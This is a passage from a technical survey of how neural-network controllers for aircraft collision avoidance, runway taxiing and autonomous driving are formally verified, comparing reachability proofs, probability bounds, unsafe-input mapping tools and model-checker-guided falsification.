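Checking single decisions can also be the first stage of a closed-loop analysis. Katz and colleagues begin by finding every advisory the network could give in each cell of the state space. If the network gives different advisories at a cell's corners, their program splits the cell straight away. If the corners agree, it calls a network verifier to check whether the advisory changes anywhere inside the cell. This stage took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a grid of equally small cells.

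#### Closed-loop proofs

Julian and Kochenderfer computed every way an encounter could develop if both aircraft stay within stated limits on turning and acceleration, and showed that both vertical and horizontal networks can be proved safe. A network doesn't have to copy the original table perfectly to be proved safe, since the VerticalCAS networks give the same advice as the table in only 94.9 percent of cases. The proofs do depend on assumptions about how the pilots fly, which for VerticalCAS are that the intruder stays in level flight and the pilot of the equipped aircraft accelerates as advised. Relaxing the limits led to potentially unsafe encounters.

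The proof for HorizontalCAS is consistent with the collisions in ACAS Xu because it concerns different networks and only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the equipped aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Many of Bak and Tran's collisions involve a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder, such as 114 and 1,100 feet per second. When they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185, their method also proved the ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounded inputs.

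That proof took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor hours. This is about a hundredth of the time for HorizontalCAS, although the ACAS Xu networks are larger. However, Bak and Tran's problem was easier in other respects, because they assume that the intruder flies straight and the equipped aircraft turns exactly as advised. Julian and Kochenderfer allow the intruder to turn and the equipped aircraft to follow its advice imprecisely.

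Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft covers more speeds but has little practical use. The lowest speed it covers is 1,000 feet per second, about 90 percent of the speed of sound at sea level, and they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

#### A bound on the collision probability

Katz and colleagues model pilots who respond a second late and sometimes respond incorrectly. After an advisory to climb, for example, the pilot accelerates downwards with probability 0.2 in each second. Ten wrong responses in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, so they add almost nothing to this bound, but they could cause a reachability proof to fail.

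The bound of 6.05 percent applies to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It comes from the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below the other aircraft. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 4.73 percent.

How finely the program divides the state space has a large effect on the bound. Katz and colleagues first tried a simpler version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. Their program split a cell whenever the cells it could lead to had very different collision probabilities. Lowering the threshold for a split produced more cells and tighter bounds, and the last row also includes splits where the choice of advisory mattered:

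| Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

For the full model, they compared the bounds with 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points and with a model check of the original lookup table. All three showed similar patterns, though the bounds for the network gave slightly higher probabilities. Some of that difference comes from grouping states into cells, so compressing the table seems to add little risk in this model. The analysis also revealed a mistake in how they had generated the networks, which they say would have been easy to overlook.

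The 6.05 percent bound is about 600 times the 0.01 percent found in simulation. The two figures are compatible because the bound covers the worst starting cell with unreliable pilots, while the simulation averages over typical encounters and tests different networks.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

As described in the previous section, Lin and colleagues proved that a taxiing aircraft stays near the centreline if its camera errors stay within measured limits. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* analyses a similar aircraft but replaces the camera with a network that generates an image for any position and heading. The generator and the controller form a single network with few enough inputs for reachability analysis to handle.

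The analysis divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and looks for those from which it is certain to stay on the runway. The share of verified cells depends on how often the controller updates the steering:

| Updates per second | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

More frequent updates make the proof harder here, although they usually improve steering. At 100 updates per second, the analysis adds a small error 100 times for every second of motion, and the enclosures become too large to prove anything. Cells without a proof are undetermined, so the 0 percent doesn't mean that the aircraft would leave the runway.

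For continuous steering, the method replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. It estimates these margins from sampled outputs, so a network verifier has to confirm them. Two leading verifiers returned no result for about 80 percent of the cells and found some margins about 5 percent too small. Widening all the margins by 10 percent reduced the verified share only to 83 percent, but most of the margins remained unconfirmed, so the result is not yet a complete proof, even for the generated images.

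### A car at an intersection

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used a model checker before training instead of after. Their simulated car had to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, avoiding another car, a pedestrian or both. They rounded positions to 2 metres and speeds to 1 or 2 metres per second. For every state and action, they then computed the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision. During and after training, the policy could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If no action met this threshold, it had to take the safest one.

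The trained policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations of each scenario. A policy trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for collisions, collided in 0.2 to 0.96 percent of runs. In the hardest scenario, the restriction lengthened the average turn from 22 steps to 28.

These simulations can't confirm the figure of 0.9999, which allows one collision in 10,000 runs. At 95 percent confidence, 10,000 collision-free runs show that the collision probability is at most 0.03 percent. A policy with a collision probability of 0.01 percent would have a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision. Confirming 0.9999 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 collision-free runs. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

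The calculation doesn't establish the figure for the trained policy either. It assumes that the car takes one chosen action and then follows the safest possible policy, but at the next step the trained policy may choose another slightly risky action.

Suppose every action must leave the robot on the platform with a probability of at least 0.998 of never falling. If the robot works once at the centre and then always takes the safest action, it falls with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so working passes the test with 0.999. Working passes again at every later visit to the centre, so the robot is allowed to keep working, and if it does, it is certain to fall eventually. The car can take only a limited number of risks because its task ends after the turn, but its risk over the whole turn can still exceed 0.01 percent.

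Two other approximations weaken the guarantee. The car moves through continuous positions, so Bouton and colleagues estimated the probabilities between grid points by interpolation. They suggest a stricter threshold to allow for the error, but don't calculate how strict it would need to be. In the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, they allowed only actions that passed the test for each separately. A joint model would have had about 23 million states, compared with 162,000 for the car alone and 30,000 for the pedestrian.

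### Mapping the inputs that cause unsafe decisions

An engineer who wants to repair a policy needs to know where it goes wrong. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the inputs for which a network makes an unsafe decision. On VCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all of them. PREMAP, which uses guaranteed bounds on the network's output, found 90.8 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5 percent in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. The advantage of sampling varies between tasks:

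| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (formation flight) | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

RF-ProVe's error was 0.3 percent on the last three tasks, while PREMAP's was zero on all four. Zero error means that every input on PREMAP's map is unsafe, but the map can miss other unsafe inputs. On VCAS, it leaves out 9.2 percent of the unsafe region. An engineer can therefore use the map to choose new training examples, but not to certify that the policy is safe everywhere outside it.

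All these figures concern single decisions, including some in states that the closed loop may never enter. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmark for whole runs. ARCH-COMP does provide a shared set of closed-loop tasks for reachability tools, and Vinzent and colleagues ran general model checkers on their own tasks, but neither compares sampled bounds with proofs. Results on one system also may not apply to another. The survey reports that many tools for checking single decisions perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ widely on other reinforcement learning tasks.

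### Using a model checker to direct the search for failures

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines a model checker with a search for failing runs. The method groups the states in recorded runs into a small graph, estimates the transition probabilities from the same data, and checks the graph with Storm. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates how much unsafe behaviour will follow from each state and action. The search starts from the states with the highest estimated risk. If a state resembles the recorded data, the search alters it slightly to reach less familiar situations.

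The method was tested on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. Further tests added a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the critic predicts high risk. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

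Storm can find only failures that appear in the graph, and the graph contains only what the recorded runs included. The results also depend on how the states are grouped. With a simpler grouping method and the same policy, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. However, Storm returns a readable path through the graph, which helps engineers explain how a failure develops. The totals don't show whether the search would have missed any of Storm's violations.

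The violations found by the search also need checking, because the search counts one whenever the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the run doesn't end in a collision. The search may also have changed the state to one the policy would never reach. Storm's violations have a similar weakness, because the critic decides which groups of states count as unsafe, and a path between groups may not match any real run. Replaying each violation from an allowed starting state would show which ones are real.

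Le and colleagues prove that the two stages together miss an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group of states already marked as high-risk. It also assumes that the critic's error is below a known limit for every state and action. The experiments don't establish either assumption, so the theorem gives no usable value of δ for these policies.
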